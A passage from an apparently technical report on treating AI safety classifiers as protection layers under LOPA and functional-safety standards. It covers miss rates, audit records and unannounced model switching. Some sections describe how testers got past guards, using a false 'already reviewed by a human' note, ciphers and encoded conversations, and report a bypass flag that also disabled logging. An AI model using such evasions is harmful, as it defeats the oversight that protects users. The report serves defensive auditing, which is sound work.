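A fault that rarely matters in ordinary use can matter much more when someone is deliberately searching for it. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that appears every five years prevents 0.2. A developer who cares about ordinary users should fix the common fault first and may never get to the rare ones. But a rare fault is as useful as a common one to an attacker who has found it.

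The same holds for the wording of a request. Zhao also cites an experiment in which an open model's accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points with format changes that didn't affect the meaning. Suppose a harmful request can take 1,000 forms and a guard misses 20 of them. Someone who picks a form at random gets through 2 per cent of the time, while someone who has learned one of the 20 gets through every time. If a tenth of demands come from people who have learned one, the PFD is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.118, and the guard no longer qualifies for a risk reduction factor of 10.

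A test on randomly chosen forms correctly estimates the 2 per cent but not the PFD, which depends on how many people know a working form. That number can change in a day. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, note that attackers control the mix of attacks, and distinguish the first successful intrusion from later ones, since intruders may exploit a newly found hole intensively until someone closes it.

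Results from testers who search for misses do not give a PFD either. Suppose a team tests 500 common requests, of which the guard misses 5, and 500 difficult ones, of which it misses 200. The raw miss rate is 20.5 per cent. If difficult requests are only 5 per cent of real demands, the miss rate on real demands is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.40, or 2.95 per cent. Zhao recommends this kind of reweighting when the real frequencies are known. Attacks have no stable frequencies to weight by, and the result depends on who searches and how. One guard that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested let through 3 per cent of one automated attacker's attempts and 19 per cent of another's.

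### Results that hold for a given effort

Official evaluators report how much effort it takes to get past a model's safeguards, but a LOPA worksheet needs a probability. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. The report states that the institute's testers found vulnerabilities in every system they examined. For some kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as to get past those of a model released six months earlier. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the change as a rise from minutes to several hours in the time needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules.

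A fortyfold rise in effort is an improvement, but it is not a risk reduction factor of 40. Suppose the time needed rises from 10 minutes to nearly 7 hours. If 1,000 people would have spent the 10 minutes and 400 of them will spend the 7 hours, successful misuse falls by a factor of 2.5. If one of the 400 publishes a working method, the others need no effort until the developer responds. Converting effort into a probability requires data on how many people try, how long they persist and how quickly working methods spread.

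Developers' results in 2026 have similar limits. Anthropic's result for its production guard came from 1,700 hours of testing and gives little evidence of what 17,000 hours would produce. Ming and colleagues warn that a guard that scores well on fixed benchmarks may still fail on threats newer than the benchmarks. Yang, who developed the rule layer he tested, found that a rule layer and a judge are worth about two independent layers, but he writes that a company facing an adaptive attacker cannot rely on this finding.

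### Can LOPA cover deliberate misuse?

Some security specialists would keep reliability methods out of this area. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Reliability and Security* (2004) summarises security researcher Crispin Cowan's view that redundancy can deal with random faults, but flaws that attackers induce need different protections. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach* also treats security as a separate problem that requires analysing a malicious actor, whereas reliability can be studied under ordinary use. Zhao holds that a reliability claim cannot replace a security argument.

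LOPA also assumes that the frequency of the initiating event and the PFD don't affect each other, because it multiplies the two. But a weak guard attracts more attackers. If a guard's miss rate rises from 2 to 10 per cent and the news doubles the number of people who try, harm rises tenfold, while the worksheet shows a fivefold rise.

Littlewood and Strigini defend using probability to describe deliberate attacks. They argue that "deliberate" describes how an attack causes a failure, and that the system's owner still does not know when the next successful attack will come. Someone who calls a system "sufficiently secure" has already made a judgement about likelihood, and writing it as a probability lets others examine it. They accept that estimates will depend heavily on expert opinion. They note that vandalism by large crowds produces plenty of data and may be fairly predictable, while extrapolating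 from past data to a single attack by a hostile government is close to impossible.

Their own method relies on miss rates for each type of attack. The rate at which two guards both miss an attack is at most the average, weighted by each type's share of attacks, of the lower of the two guards' miss rates on that type. This limit holds however the guards' failures are correlated. In the example below, attackers first split evenly between two types of attack, then all switch to the second.

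| | Miss rate, type 1 | Miss rate, type 2 | Even mix | All type 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard A | 2% | 40% | 21% | 40% |
| Guard B | 30% | 5% | 17.5% | 5% |
| Both together, at most | 2% | 5% | 3.5% | 5% |

Guard A's miss rate nearly doubles when attackers switch to other types of request, but the upper limit on the pair's miss rate rises only from 3.5 to 5 per cent. A company can use such a table to choose guards with different weaknesses, even if it distrusts the numbers. The limit no longer holds if attackers search within a type for requests that get past both guards.

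The two positions conflict less if the analyst treats casual misuse and determined attack as separate scenarios. Casual misuse, where many people make a few attempts each, resembles an ordinary demand profile that changes quickly, and LOPA can cover it if the owner keeps measuring the miss rate on recent demands. Tests on random or stored cases can't supply a PFD for the determined attack scenario, where the analyst can only report how much effort testers put in and what they found.

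## What must an auditor be able to check?

A guard's miss rate changes with its users and its updates, so an analyst who wants to credit the guard has to know when the rate was last measured, on which cases, and what has changed since. LOPA's fourth test, auditability, covers this evidence. Primatech calls a layer auditable if its design lets people confirm periodically that it works, that it prevents the consequence in its scenario, that it achieves the claimed probability of failure on demand (PFD), and that the site's testing and maintenance systems are running. To pass, a layer also needs access security and management of change, because a test result is valid only until someone alters the safeguard.

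### What an audit of a plant covers

Bridges and Casarez (2020), in *LOPA in Action*, describe the protocol their consultancy uses. From each of a site's hazard reviews, the auditor picks at least three scenarios with severe consequences and draws about 5 causes and 10 safeguards from them, so a site with five reviews yields roughly 75 items. The auditor looks up each item of equipment in the maintenance system and checks that staff inspect and test it and that the last test was on schedule. For an alarm, the auditor also asks how long the operator has to respond and whether the site has records of drills.

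Bridges and Casarez call this an administrative check, because the auditor reads evidence that other people collected. For a relief valve, the evidence starts with a datasheet showing that the valve is large enough for the scenario. At least every four years, a certified inspector removes the valve, raises the pressure on it until it opens, and records that pressure. The site keeps the results for the life of the process.

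OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (2002), the American workplace regulator's rule for chemical plants, requires each test record to give the date, the tester's name, the equipment's serial number, a description of the test and the result. In a 1996 letter, OSHA explained that it intended sites to document both positive and negative results. The same rule would stop a classifier's owner from filing only the run that the classifier passed.

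An auditor must also be able to check how often the causes of a scenario occur. Bridges and Casarez argue that letting an initiating event become more frequent is no different from letting a protection layer fail. If an update raises the share of harmful requests that a model answers from 1 to 2 per cent, the harm doubles even if the model's guard performs as before.

### The record for a classifier

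Plants write a safety requirements specification for each automatic shutdown, and *Is It Really An Independent Protection Layer?* (2010) proposes similar documents for other layers. The table adapts the idea to a classifier.

| Entry | Relief valve | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | The overpressure case it has to relieve | The harmful request or action, its route to the classifier, and what has to happen after a flag |
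| Identity | Serial number | Exact version of the classifier and of the guarded model |
| Settings | Opening pressure | Threshold, instructions to the classifier, number of cases it judges at once |
| Specification | Required flow and design code | Dated text of the policy that defines harm |
| Test | Pressure test by a certified inspector | Origin and date of the test cases, who labelled them, and whether the developers had seen them |
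| Results | Opening pressure at every test | Misses, number of demands, upper confidence limit and false alarm rate at every test |
| Time out of service | Periods with an isolation valve closed | Outages, time-outs, exempt accounts and unrouted traffic |
| Changes | Repairs and replacements | Every new version, threshold, policy or server, with the approval and the retest |

The record should include the settings because they can determine whether a guard qualifies for any credit. Yang ran the same recorded version of Opus under two sets of collection conditions. It missed 48 of 560 dangerous actions under one and 72 under the other, giving risk reduction factors of 11.7 and 7.8. Only the first meets LOPA's tenfold minimum.

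Bypasses are harder to record for software than for valves. CCPS's *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass* recommends locks on the valves that bypass a device, passwords for bypassing programmable devices, and compensating measures while a safeguard is bypassed. The flag that disabled Anthropic's classifiers on its contractor platforms also disabled logging, so an auditor who relied on the classifiers' own log would have found no bypass. Comparing the guard's log with an independent count of the model's requests can reveal one. If the model answered a million requests and the guard logged 960,000 verdicts, 4 per cent of requests had no guard. Assuming harmful requests are spread evenly, the guard's risk reduction factor cannot exceed 25.

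OSHA requires a plant to consider the technical basis and safety effect of a change before making it, but exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification. A new valve of the same rating qualifies. Every new version of a classifier needs a fresh joint test with the other guards, even though it may seem to qualify if the specification is only a maximum miss rate. Suppose the old version misses 50 of 1,000 harmful cases, and a second guard misses 5 of those 50. The new version misses only 40, but the second guard misses 30 of them, so the pair's risk reduction factor falls from 200 to 33.

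A policy change can cost a classifier its credit as a protection layer even if the classifier stays just as accurate. Anthropic states that Claude Opus 5 has the same safeguards as Claude Fable 5, except that Opus 5's safeguards let users look for vulnerabilities in source code. An analyst who had credited the classifiers as protection against that activity would have to remove the credit when moving to Opus 5.

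Bridges and Casarez schedule the first audit of a layer at about one year and later ones every five years. An owner who retrains a classifier every quarter would produce 20 versions between later audits, so a change to the classifier should also trigger an audit.

### Which model gave the verdict?

The identity entry can be wrong without anyone noticing. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches, but Opus 4.8 answered 50 of them. Of those 50, 12 followed a refusal in the transcript and two left a visible sequence of versions. The other 36 were detected only through the per-call record of the served model.

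The switches were more common with some kinds of content. Opus 4.8 judged 79 per cent of the dangerous actions in the held-out collection, 50 per cent in the second collection and 32 per cent in the project's own benchmark. Yang had planned to analyse only the batches from the version that answered most often, but that would have left 279 of the 560 dangerous actions, so he kept every batch. He makes no claim about the cause of the switches.

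A rare substitution can matter a great deal if it happens mainly on harmful cases. Suppose a company has tested a version that misses 5 per cent of harmful cases, and its substitute misses 20 per cent. If the substitute handles 1 per cent of all traffic but 79 per cent of the demands, the PFD is 0.21 × 0.05 + 0.79 × 0.20 = 0.17. The risk reduction factor is then about 6, rather than the 20 in the company's paperwork.

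Switching Opus versions made little difference to independence in Yang's data, because neither version's misses correlated noticeably with the rule layer's. Miss rates varied more between versions. If "review" counts as a catch, Sonnet 5 missed 95 dangerous actions and the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21. Yang attributes most of that gap to the version, though the collection conditions also differed. A company that moved from 4.6 to 5, expecting the newer model to be better, could have seen its risk reduction factor fall from 27 to 6.

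### A guard bought as a hosted service

A company that rents a guard model usually has neither the weights nor control over when they change. The name in its configuration file may not identify a version. When Yang requested a judge called "deepseek-chat", DeepSeek's V4 Flash model answered all 1,638 calls. He recommends logging which model answers each call.

Some model switches are deliberate. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that Claude may switch a request from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8 when a safety classifier flags possible offensive hacking. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results. Switching is on by default in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, but API customers have to turn it on. Yang collected his verdicts through a coding assistant, and many of his test cases were attack commands. This mechanism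 may therefore explain some of the switches he saw, but he did not test it.

According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, for about an hour after the API switches to a substitute model, it can send later requests in the conversation straight to that model. Those replies name the model that answered but don't mark the handoff. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes a similar difficulty in Claude Code, which recorded switches in a separate log event, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had answered.

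Refusals by the model provider are a particular problem for guards because guards read dangerous material, which sets off the provider's own classifiers. When a model on Anthropic's API declines a request before writing anything, the customer's software receives a successful response with no content and a stop reason of "refusal". If the software treats the absence of an objection as approval, the harmful action goes ahead. Yang had a similar problem with another team's risky shell commands, when a platform filter stopped every Haiku reply in four batches covering 40 commands. An auditor should send the guard inputs that provoke a refusal and check that the system blocks the action.

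A provider might also alter replies without changing the model's name. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that Anthropic apologised in June 2026 for hidden guardrails on Fable 5, which altered the model's answers when Anthropic suspected distillation (training another model on its outputs). Anthropic then made the intervention visible by routing such requests to Opus 4.8. To catch changes that a version log might not show, a buyer can rerun a fixed set of harmful cases every day. With 100 cases, a rise in the miss rate from 5 to 20 per cent would be obvious.

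The buyer needs the provider to name the version in every reply, give notice of changes, and keep the old version available long enough for a retest. Anthropic lets API customers name up to three substitute models, so they can restrict switching to models they have tested. Anthropic does not publish its default routing for every model, so a buyer who uses the default cannot list in advance every model that might act as the guard. If a provider won't identify the version that is running, the buyer's test results may apply to a different product and cannot justify credit as a protection layer.

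### Does it matter that nobody can read the weights?

An auditor can't tell which cases a classifier will miss by reading its millions or billions of weights. The classifier can still be auditable, because LOPA audits performance and records. Plants already credit human operators as a safeguard, although nobody can inspect how an operator's brain reaches a decision. For a PFD of 0.1, Bridges and Casarez require that 90 per cent of recorded drills show the necessary speed and reliability, and for 0.01 they require 99 per cent.

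The OSHA rule requires employers to give auditors the information they need, even if it is a trade secret, though employers may ask for a confidentiality agreement. A supplier that withholds its version history and test results from the auditor therefore fails the auditability test, whether or not its product uses a neural network.

The opposing view is that if nobody can inspect a function, nobody can verify it under conditions they have not tested. Primatech's attributes partly support this view, since they require a layer to work in every operating mode where the hazard can occur and under all relevant conditions. Physics helps an engineer extend a valve test to other conditions, because a valve that opens at 10 bar should also open at 12. A person can read a rule layer and notice that no rule mentions a certain kind of command. Yang remarks that rules, unlike language-model judges, are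 easy to audit, but does not measure this.

Classifiers offer no comparable way to reason from tested cases to untested ones. Government testers found that they could completely bypass early versions of Anthropic's classifiers by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the material. A random sample of ordinary harmful requests would probably not have contained such a note, and reading the weights would not have revealed the weakness.

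The disagreement is about which demands the credit covers. The measured miss rate applies to demands from the same mix as the test, even if nobody understands the weights, but not to a language, file type or attack that was absent from the test. Readable rules have the same problem, as Yang's held-out collection showed, though they make it easier to predict where the gaps are.

An auditor can limit the claim by assuming that the guard misses every demand in an untested condition. Suppose the guard misses 5 per cent of demands in tested conditions, and a share s of real demands occurs in untested ones. The PFD is then s + (1 − s) × 0.05, which stays below 0.1 only while s is below about 5 per cent. The record therefore has to show which conditions the test cases covered and how common the others are.

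### What outside reviewers received

Government bodies have examined deployed AI safeguards in some depth. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute tested several versions of the classifiers that guard Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the company gave them, and the table compares that list with the audit record.

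| Entry in the record | What Anthropic lists |
|---|---|
| Specification | Detailed content policy, including prohibited requests and the criteria for judging answers |
| Identity and design | Early and later versions of the classifiers, with details of the architecture |
| Results | Known vulnerabilities, internal safeguards reports and direct access to classifier scores |
| Guarded model's failures | Versions of the model from completely unprotected to fully protected |
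| Time out of service and bypasses | Nothing listed |
| Log of changes | Nothing listed |

Testers with this access found problems that a paperwork check would have missed. Besides the false review note, they found ciphers that hid harmful requests, and a general method of encoding harmful conversations that led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards. They could also have measured a conditional miss rate by collecting an unprotected model's harmful answers and running the classifiers on them, but Anthropic's account does not include such a rate.

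The reviewers' own statement, the AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, is much shorter. It confirms that Anthropic and OpenAI gave in-depth access, including to non-public tooling and details of their safeguards. The news site CyberScoop reports that the two companies gave government researchers access to models, classifiers and training data.

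Anthropic published its account in September 2025, when its biological weapons classifiers had been off on the contractor platforms for about four months. Testers were looking for inputs that could get past the classifiers. Discovering that the classifiers were off would have required comparing the number of requests with the number of verdicts, which takes access to production records.

An auditor can also lose access to a model. In September 2026, ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had not submitted Mythos 5.1 to the AI Security Institute before release, though it had given similar American organisations access. The model has looser safeguards than the public version and is available only to approved partners. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points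 out that a later review can still find problems, but too late for the developer to change the safeguards before launch. Anthropic and the institute both describe their work together as voluntary. By contrast, the OSHA rule requires a covered chemical plant to certify an audit at least every three years and document that it has corrected the deficiencies.

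## What do functional-safety standards allow for learned safety functions?

To claim more than a tenfold risk reduction for an automatic safeguard, a company needs good test results and also has to build and manage the safeguard to a functional-safety standard, which sets rules for equipment that people rely on to work correctly. IEC 61508 is the general standard, and IEC 61511 adapts it to the process industries. Both were written with sensors, logic controllers and hand-written programs in mind.

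### Random and systematic failure

IEC 61508 distinguishes two kinds of failure. A random hardware failure happens at an unpredictable time because a part has degraded, as when a relay corrodes. A systematic failure has a definite cause that can be removed only by changing the design, manufacture, procedures or documentation. If a programmer sets a pressure trip to 100 bar instead of 10, the trip won't activate between 10 and 100 bar, and neither will an identical replacement.

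Engineers calculate the effect of random failures from fault rates and test intervals, and check that the resulting PFD falls in the required SIL band. For systematic failures, they normally follow lists of design, review and testing techniques instead of calculating their effect. These lists get more demanding as the SIL rises, and under the standard, this work counts as grounds for confidence.

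By this definition a classifier's misses are systematic. With the same weights, settings and input, it misses the same case again, and only retraining or another design change will fix that. (A language-model judge may vary its verdict from run to run, but its chance of missing a given input is still a product of its design.)

A calculation limited to hardware can leave out most of a classifier's failures. Suppose that the electronics of a camera that stops a robot develop 0.01 dangerous faults a year and engineers test them annually. Their probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 band. If the camera's neural network also misses 5 per cent of people, the PFD of the whole function is 1 − 0.995 × 0.95, or 0.055, which is in the SIL 1 band, although a datasheet could truthfully give SIL 2 for the hardware. The car industry has a separate standard, ISO 21448, for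 hazards that arise when a function performs too poorly even though nothing has broken.

### Why an ordinary control system stops at a factor of 10

A plant's basic process control system runs the plant from day to day. IEC 61511 limits a protection layer in that system to a risk reduction factor of 10, or a PFD no lower than 0.1, unless the company designs and manages it to the standard. The gauge alarm in the tank example had a PFD of 0.1 for this reason.

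If a control system failure is the initiating event, the analyst may not assume a dangerous failure rate below one per 100,000 hours, or about 0.09 per year. The analyst may also credit no more than two of the control system's protection layers in one scenario, and only one if a control system failure started the scenario.

A PFD below 0.1 falls in the SIL 1 band, so a company that claimed it for an ordinary controller would be claiming a SIL without doing the work a SIL requires. Operators switch ordinary controllers to manual, engineers adjust their settings, and hidden faults in them may go unchecked. Component failure data would not show any of this.

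A classifier outside the safety system falls under the same limit. Suppose a network detects gas leaks in camera images and closes a valve through the ordinary control system. Even if it catches all 299 independent leaks in a test, which supports a miss rate below 1 per cent, it gets credit for a risk reduction factor of at most 10. A network that misses 20 per cent of leaks doesn't qualify for a factor of 10.

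IEC 61511 does not apply to a company that runs a chat service, but the reasons for its limit on the risk reduction credited to control systems do. The company may edit its policy every week, exempt some accounts and replace the classifier every quarter. If it has four filters with a PFD of 0.1 each, multiplying the PFDs gives a risk reduction factor of 10,000. The rule for control systems would allow a factor of 100, or only 10 if the analyst treats the guarded model as the control system whose failure starts the scenario.

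### What IEC 61508 has on artificial intelligence

Part 3 of IEC 61508 covers software, including software written in a general-purpose programming language for a process plant's safety system. Its tables grade development techniques for each SIL. In the 2010 second edition, the software architecture table has a row for "artificial intelligence – fault correction". According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, that edition does not recommend AI at SIL 2, 3 or 4, and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1.

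"Not recommended" is weaker than a ban. A developer can still use the technique if they justify it during safety planning and the assessor agrees with the justification. The row is also narrower than the blog post suggests, since its title refers to AI that corrects faults, not AI that detects a person or a harmful message.

IEC 61508 gives the developer of a classifier very little to follow. *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, an article from KAN, a German body that represents workplace safety in standards work, says the standard has "no usable information" on the subject. The article's two writers are from the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers.

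For process plants, Myklebust and colleagues expect AI to be part of an automatic shutdown function only "in rare cases". A company that did this would need extra stages of work that existing functional-safety standards do not cover, including analysing the hazards the AI introduces, preparing data, training, monitoring for drift and deciding when to retrain. It is unsettled which parts of this work belong in IEC 61508 and which in IEC 61511.

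### TR 5469: usage levels and technology classes

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), better known as TR 5469, is a technical report that sorts uses of AI by how much they can affect a safety function. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is the identical Indian edition. The examples in the table are illustrations.

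| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make automatic decisions | A network that detects a person and stops a robot |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without making such decisions | A network that checks a safety sensor for signs of wear |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automatic decisions | A tool that writes shutdown logic |
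| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions | A tool that suggests test cases to an engineer |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | An optimiser that changes how often a trip has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A scheduling model in a sealed-off computing environment |

The report also puts AI technology in three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing standards. Class II technology cannot be fully developed and reviewed that way, but extra methods can compensate. For Class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk enough. One product may contain several classes. The code libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, while the network itself is more likely to be Class II or III. A simple formula with a few parameters that an engineer can check may also be Class I,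 even if a program derived those parameters from data.

At levels A1 to C, the report assumes that all learning takes place during development. A model may continue to learn in service only at level D. A guard that updates itself on each day's traffic would therefore be outside the scheme unless it had no effect on safety.

Crediting a classifier can change its usage level. Level C includes AI that provides additional risk reduction and whose failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable. A leak detector that a plant runs as an extra and leaves out of the LOPA calculation could go there. But suppose the calculated accident frequency without the detector is 1 in 5,000 years and the target is 1 in 10,000. If the analyst relies on the detector for the missing factor of 2, its failure becomes critical, and it belongs at level A1, which has much heavier requirements.

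TR 5469 does not attach a PFD, a maximum SIL or a risk reduction factor to any combination of level and class. Under TR 5469, the required level of safety is the same whether or not a system uses AI. For evidence, it suggests deriving an acceptable failure rate from the target for the whole system and sizing the test set to match. Because it is a technical report, it contains no requirements that a product could be certified against.

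KAN's article, written while the report was still a draft, criticises both scales. The usage levels do not account for how dangerous the whole system is, so a network that stops a small conveyor gets the same level as one that stops a press. The technology classes depend on whether a technology fits existing or future standards, but the report exists because current standards do not address AI. The article suggests classifying AI by its own properties, such as its complexity and how well people can explain its decisions. The objection to the classes is reasonable, because two assessors could agree on everything about a network and still disagree about whether the available extra methods make it Class II.

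### A conventional function that supervises a learned one

The report's chapter on architecture describes a conventional safety function that calculates an acceptable range for the current conditions and keeps the AI component's output within it. If a learned controller sets a furnace to 950°C and the limit is 900°C, the function lowers the setting to 900°C. The limit has to allow for delay, so a furnace that keeps heating after the burner shuts off needs an earlier cut-off. If the limits are too tight, the system behaves like the limiter and the AI adds nothing. The chapter also describes the arrangement that Myklebust and colleagues adapted, in which a supervisor switches to a simple backup.

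In LOPA terms, the learned controller is a source of initiating events, and the conventional function is the credited protection layer. A classifier used as a guard is instead the protection layer itself. A range check can't catch a wrong "harmless", because "harmless" is always a valid output, and a rule that could recognise every miss would make the classifier unnecessary.

A supervisor can still check the classifier's input, for example by stopping a robot whenever the camera image is too dark or too unlike the training images. If the classifier misses 5 per cent of people, and the supervisor rejects the images in three-fifths of those cases, the miss rate falls to 2 per cent. The remaining misses occur on images that look normal to the supervisor. TR 5469 warns that simple limits on inputs are unlikely to detect gaps in the training data when the input is as complex as an image, and that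 classifiers often assign high confidence to wrong answers.

The supervisor may itself be an AI model, but its developer must then justify its independence. The report also describes networks that vote, and lists ways to make them differ, including separate teams, labelling rules, training data and sensors. It describes independently trained models as unlikely to make errors on the same test cases, but the results from Knight and Leveson's programs and Chang and colleagues' models suggest otherwise. The report adds that an argument for freedom from common cause failure should rest on verification and on simulations that show no shared failures, though an absence of shared failures is persuasive only if the simulations contain enough hard cases.

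Sources also disagree about the role of people in this design. Myklebust and colleagues propose a human supervisor, supported by separate monitoring software, partly because users would trust the system more. TR 5469 warns that a human supervisor may not reduce the risk enough and can add to it. In its example, a self-driving car slows down for black ice that the driver cannot see. The driver does not understand why it slowed and takes over.

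### TS 22440 and the next IEC 61508

ISO and IEC are writing a technical specification, TS 22440, which can set requirements, unlike TR 5469. Part 3, *Artificial Intelligence*, will contain examples of application. It was at the committee stage when its voting and comment period closed on 10 April 2026, so the text could still change.

Committee members have said little in public about what the specification will permit. Michael Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, described its direction in a mailing-list post before a meeting in Sydney, *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (2025). He wrote that some people would not regulate risk reduction below SIL 1 too strongly, meaning a factor of 10 or less, the range open to ordinary control systems. But he has seen people put data into a system and cheer when it behaves well, so he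 thinks it reasonable to ask them for managed requirements, controlled versions and solid proof that the concept works. If the specification follows this direction, even a classifier that claims only a tenfold risk reduction may need that evidence.

The safety consultancy and certifier exida published an undated summary of a less optimistic talk. According to the summary, the work is taking longer than expected, and the speaker asks whether the proposed methods are suitable or whether crucial ones are still undiscovered.

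The talk also covers how TS 22440 will fit with the third edition of IEC 61508. KAN's article reported no plans to address AI in the revision then under way. By 2024, TR 5469 listed the rows on AI fault correction and on software that reconfigures itself while running as under review for future editions. Until a new edition replaces the 2010 text, developers have to agree any use of AI above SIL 1 with an assessor case by case. Neither TR 5469 nor TS 22440 is mandatory, but Myklebust and colleagues expect certification bodies to ask for both. They advise developers to select the parts relevant to their product.

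### Machinery, railways and ships

From 20 January 2027, the EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation will require an independent body to assess safety components whose behaviour is fully or partly self-evolving through machine learning, and machines with such systems built in. This requirement will take effect before these standards settle how to carry out the assessment. The makers of many other machines can declare conformity themselves. The regulation also bars a machine from changing its own settings or rules, even while learning, if the change could create a hazard. It does not assign a SIL to learned functions. It is open to interpretation whether "partly self-evolving" includes a network whose weights the maker freezes before sale, which matters because most industrial classifiers are frozen.

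A draft amendment to EN 50716, the European railway software standard, deals directly with machine learning. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* reproduces the April 2026 draft, which was open for comment until 26 June 2026. The amendment adds guidance but no new technical requirements. It explains that the standard's table of architecture techniques, which includes a row for AI and machine learning, applies to software that runs on the railway, not to tools that help engineers write it.

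If machine learning performs a function that has a SIL, the draft expects conventional development of the software that defines and trains the model, and an integrity level for the complete software that matches the function. It then lists four problems that nobody can yet be confident of solving, even with methods now in development:

- The training data must be complete and accurate enough that an unrepresented situation is unlikely to arise in practice.
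- Nobody can analyse the structure of the trained software, so nobody knows how much of it a test has covered.
- Engineers have to check that the software learned the intended function, although its purpose is to handle cases that nobody specified.
- Small changes to the input can fool the software, which learns associations and not causes.

The draft thus leaves a route to a learned function with a SIL, but it doesn't offer a way to complete it.

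*Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025), from the ship certifier Bureau Veritas, recommends how to assess a machine-learning system, including its data, monitoring and maintenance. It excludes language models and the integration of machine learning into larger systems. LOPA credit depends on how the classifier connects to the sensor, the valve and the other layers, so following the guidelines would not justify credit.

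### What existing certificates cover

A certificate for a product that contains AI may not cover the AI's judgement. TR 5469 gives the example of TensorRT, NVIDIA software that converts a trained network into a form that runs efficiently. It describes TensorRT as certified, while the tools that developers use to train networks generally are not. This certification supports the claim that the computer runs the network correctly. If the network has learned to miss people in dark clothing, the certified software will reproduce those misses.

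The closest example of a certified learned function described so far is Invanta's camera sensor. It is certified to SIL 1, the only level at which the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 does not advise against AI. The certificate covers the sensor, not the controller and brakes of a robot cell. The buyer should ask for the certifier's report and check whether it covers only the hardware and its self-checks or also the network's miss rate, and if so, for what lighting, distances and clothing.

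### Can a learned function have a SIL at all?

Safety engineers who doubt that a learned function can meet a SIL argue that a SIL requires a specification. An engineer can trace "close the valve at 10 bar" to a line of code and a test. For a neural network, the training data replace most of the specification. The requirement "detect every pedestrian" does not list the forms a pedestrian can take, such as a person in a wheelchair, an example from TR 5469. Adding images to fix one kind of miss may also create another, so developers cannot verify each fix on its own as they would in conventional software. The railway draft's four problems are part of the same argument.

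Other engineers focus on the result. IEC 61508 already includes probabilistic testing, and TR 5469 describes it as applicable to AI if the developer defines a target probability and a systematic set of tests. Some learned functions can also have precise requirements. IEC 61496, a standard for devices that detect people near machines, defines detection through measurable conditions, such as a certain number of pixels returning a value within tolerance. Those conditions apply whatever software produces the value.

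No one runs enough tests on a conventional SIL 3 program to measure its failure rate, so its rating depends on how carefully people developed it. If a classifier has passed thousands of independent demands, those results are direct evidence about its failures that no one has for the conventional program. But they cover only the kinds of demand tested.

The disagreement is largely over whether test results can replace the prescribed development process. IEC 61508 requires both a numerical target for hardware and a process for systematic faults. Under the 2010 text, a classifier could therefore have a PFD in the SIL 2 band and still not qualify as a SIL 2 function. Those who reject the substitution have the better reading of the current standard, but there is a reasonable case for changing it, at least for functions whose inputs engineers can test thoroughly.

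Kindermann thinks that an engineer who used AI in a safety function today would have to explain after an accident why they took the risk, but that one day an engineer may have to explain why they did not use it. He reports that some people think that day will never come, while others think it has already come for applications with simpler inputs than a self-driving car's. If there are few enough possible inputs, a developer can test them all. A network that reads three temperature sensors, each with 100 possible values, has a million possible inputs, which can be tested in minutes. A camera image has far too many possible versions, so the developer has to test a sample.

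## What credit is defensible?

An analyst who has a guard's test results and audit record still has to enter one number for the guard on the LOPA worksheet. In an earlier example, the model answers 100 of 10,000 harmful requests. The guard misses 5 per cent of harmful requests in general but 40 of those 100, so 40 harmful answers get out. The table shows what the worksheet would predict under each of five possible credits.

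| Credit | Calculation | Harmful answers predicted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 answers, guard ignored | 100 |
| One factor of 10 for model and guard together | 10,000 / 10 | 1,000 |
| Partial credit, from the conditional miss rate | 100 × 0.40 | 40 |
| A factor of 10 for the guard | 100 / 10 | 10 |
| More than 10, here 20 from the overall miss rate | 100 / 20 | 5 |

Partial credit gives the right figure because it uses the guard's measured performance on cases where the model fails. Analysts often lack those measurements or doubt that they will continue to hold, so the other four answers also have defenders.

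### No credit

The strict position is that a layer gets no credit if it depends on the initiating event or on another layer. *Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis* (Jin and Summers, 2016) describes this as a basic assumption of LOPA. A guard on an AI model nearly always depends to some extent on the model's failure.

Giving no credit requires no evidence, and it is the right answer if the company has never run the guard on its model's own failures or cannot name the version that is running. Good general evidence does not justify credit if the company's own results are bad. Bridges and colleagues describe a site that follows industry advice on its relief valves but finds the same two compromised at every test. Those valves do not qualify for credit, even if the published figures for such valves are good.

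Jin and Summers call it pessimistic to disregard a partly dependent layer, and this pessimism has drawbacks. Bridges and colleagues think the process industries tend to overestimate risk and buy safety systems they do not need. With an AI guard, the result may instead be too little protection, because a manager who sees a zero on the worksheet may stop paying for the guard, although in the example it stops 60 of every 100 harmful answers.

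### One credit for the model and its guard

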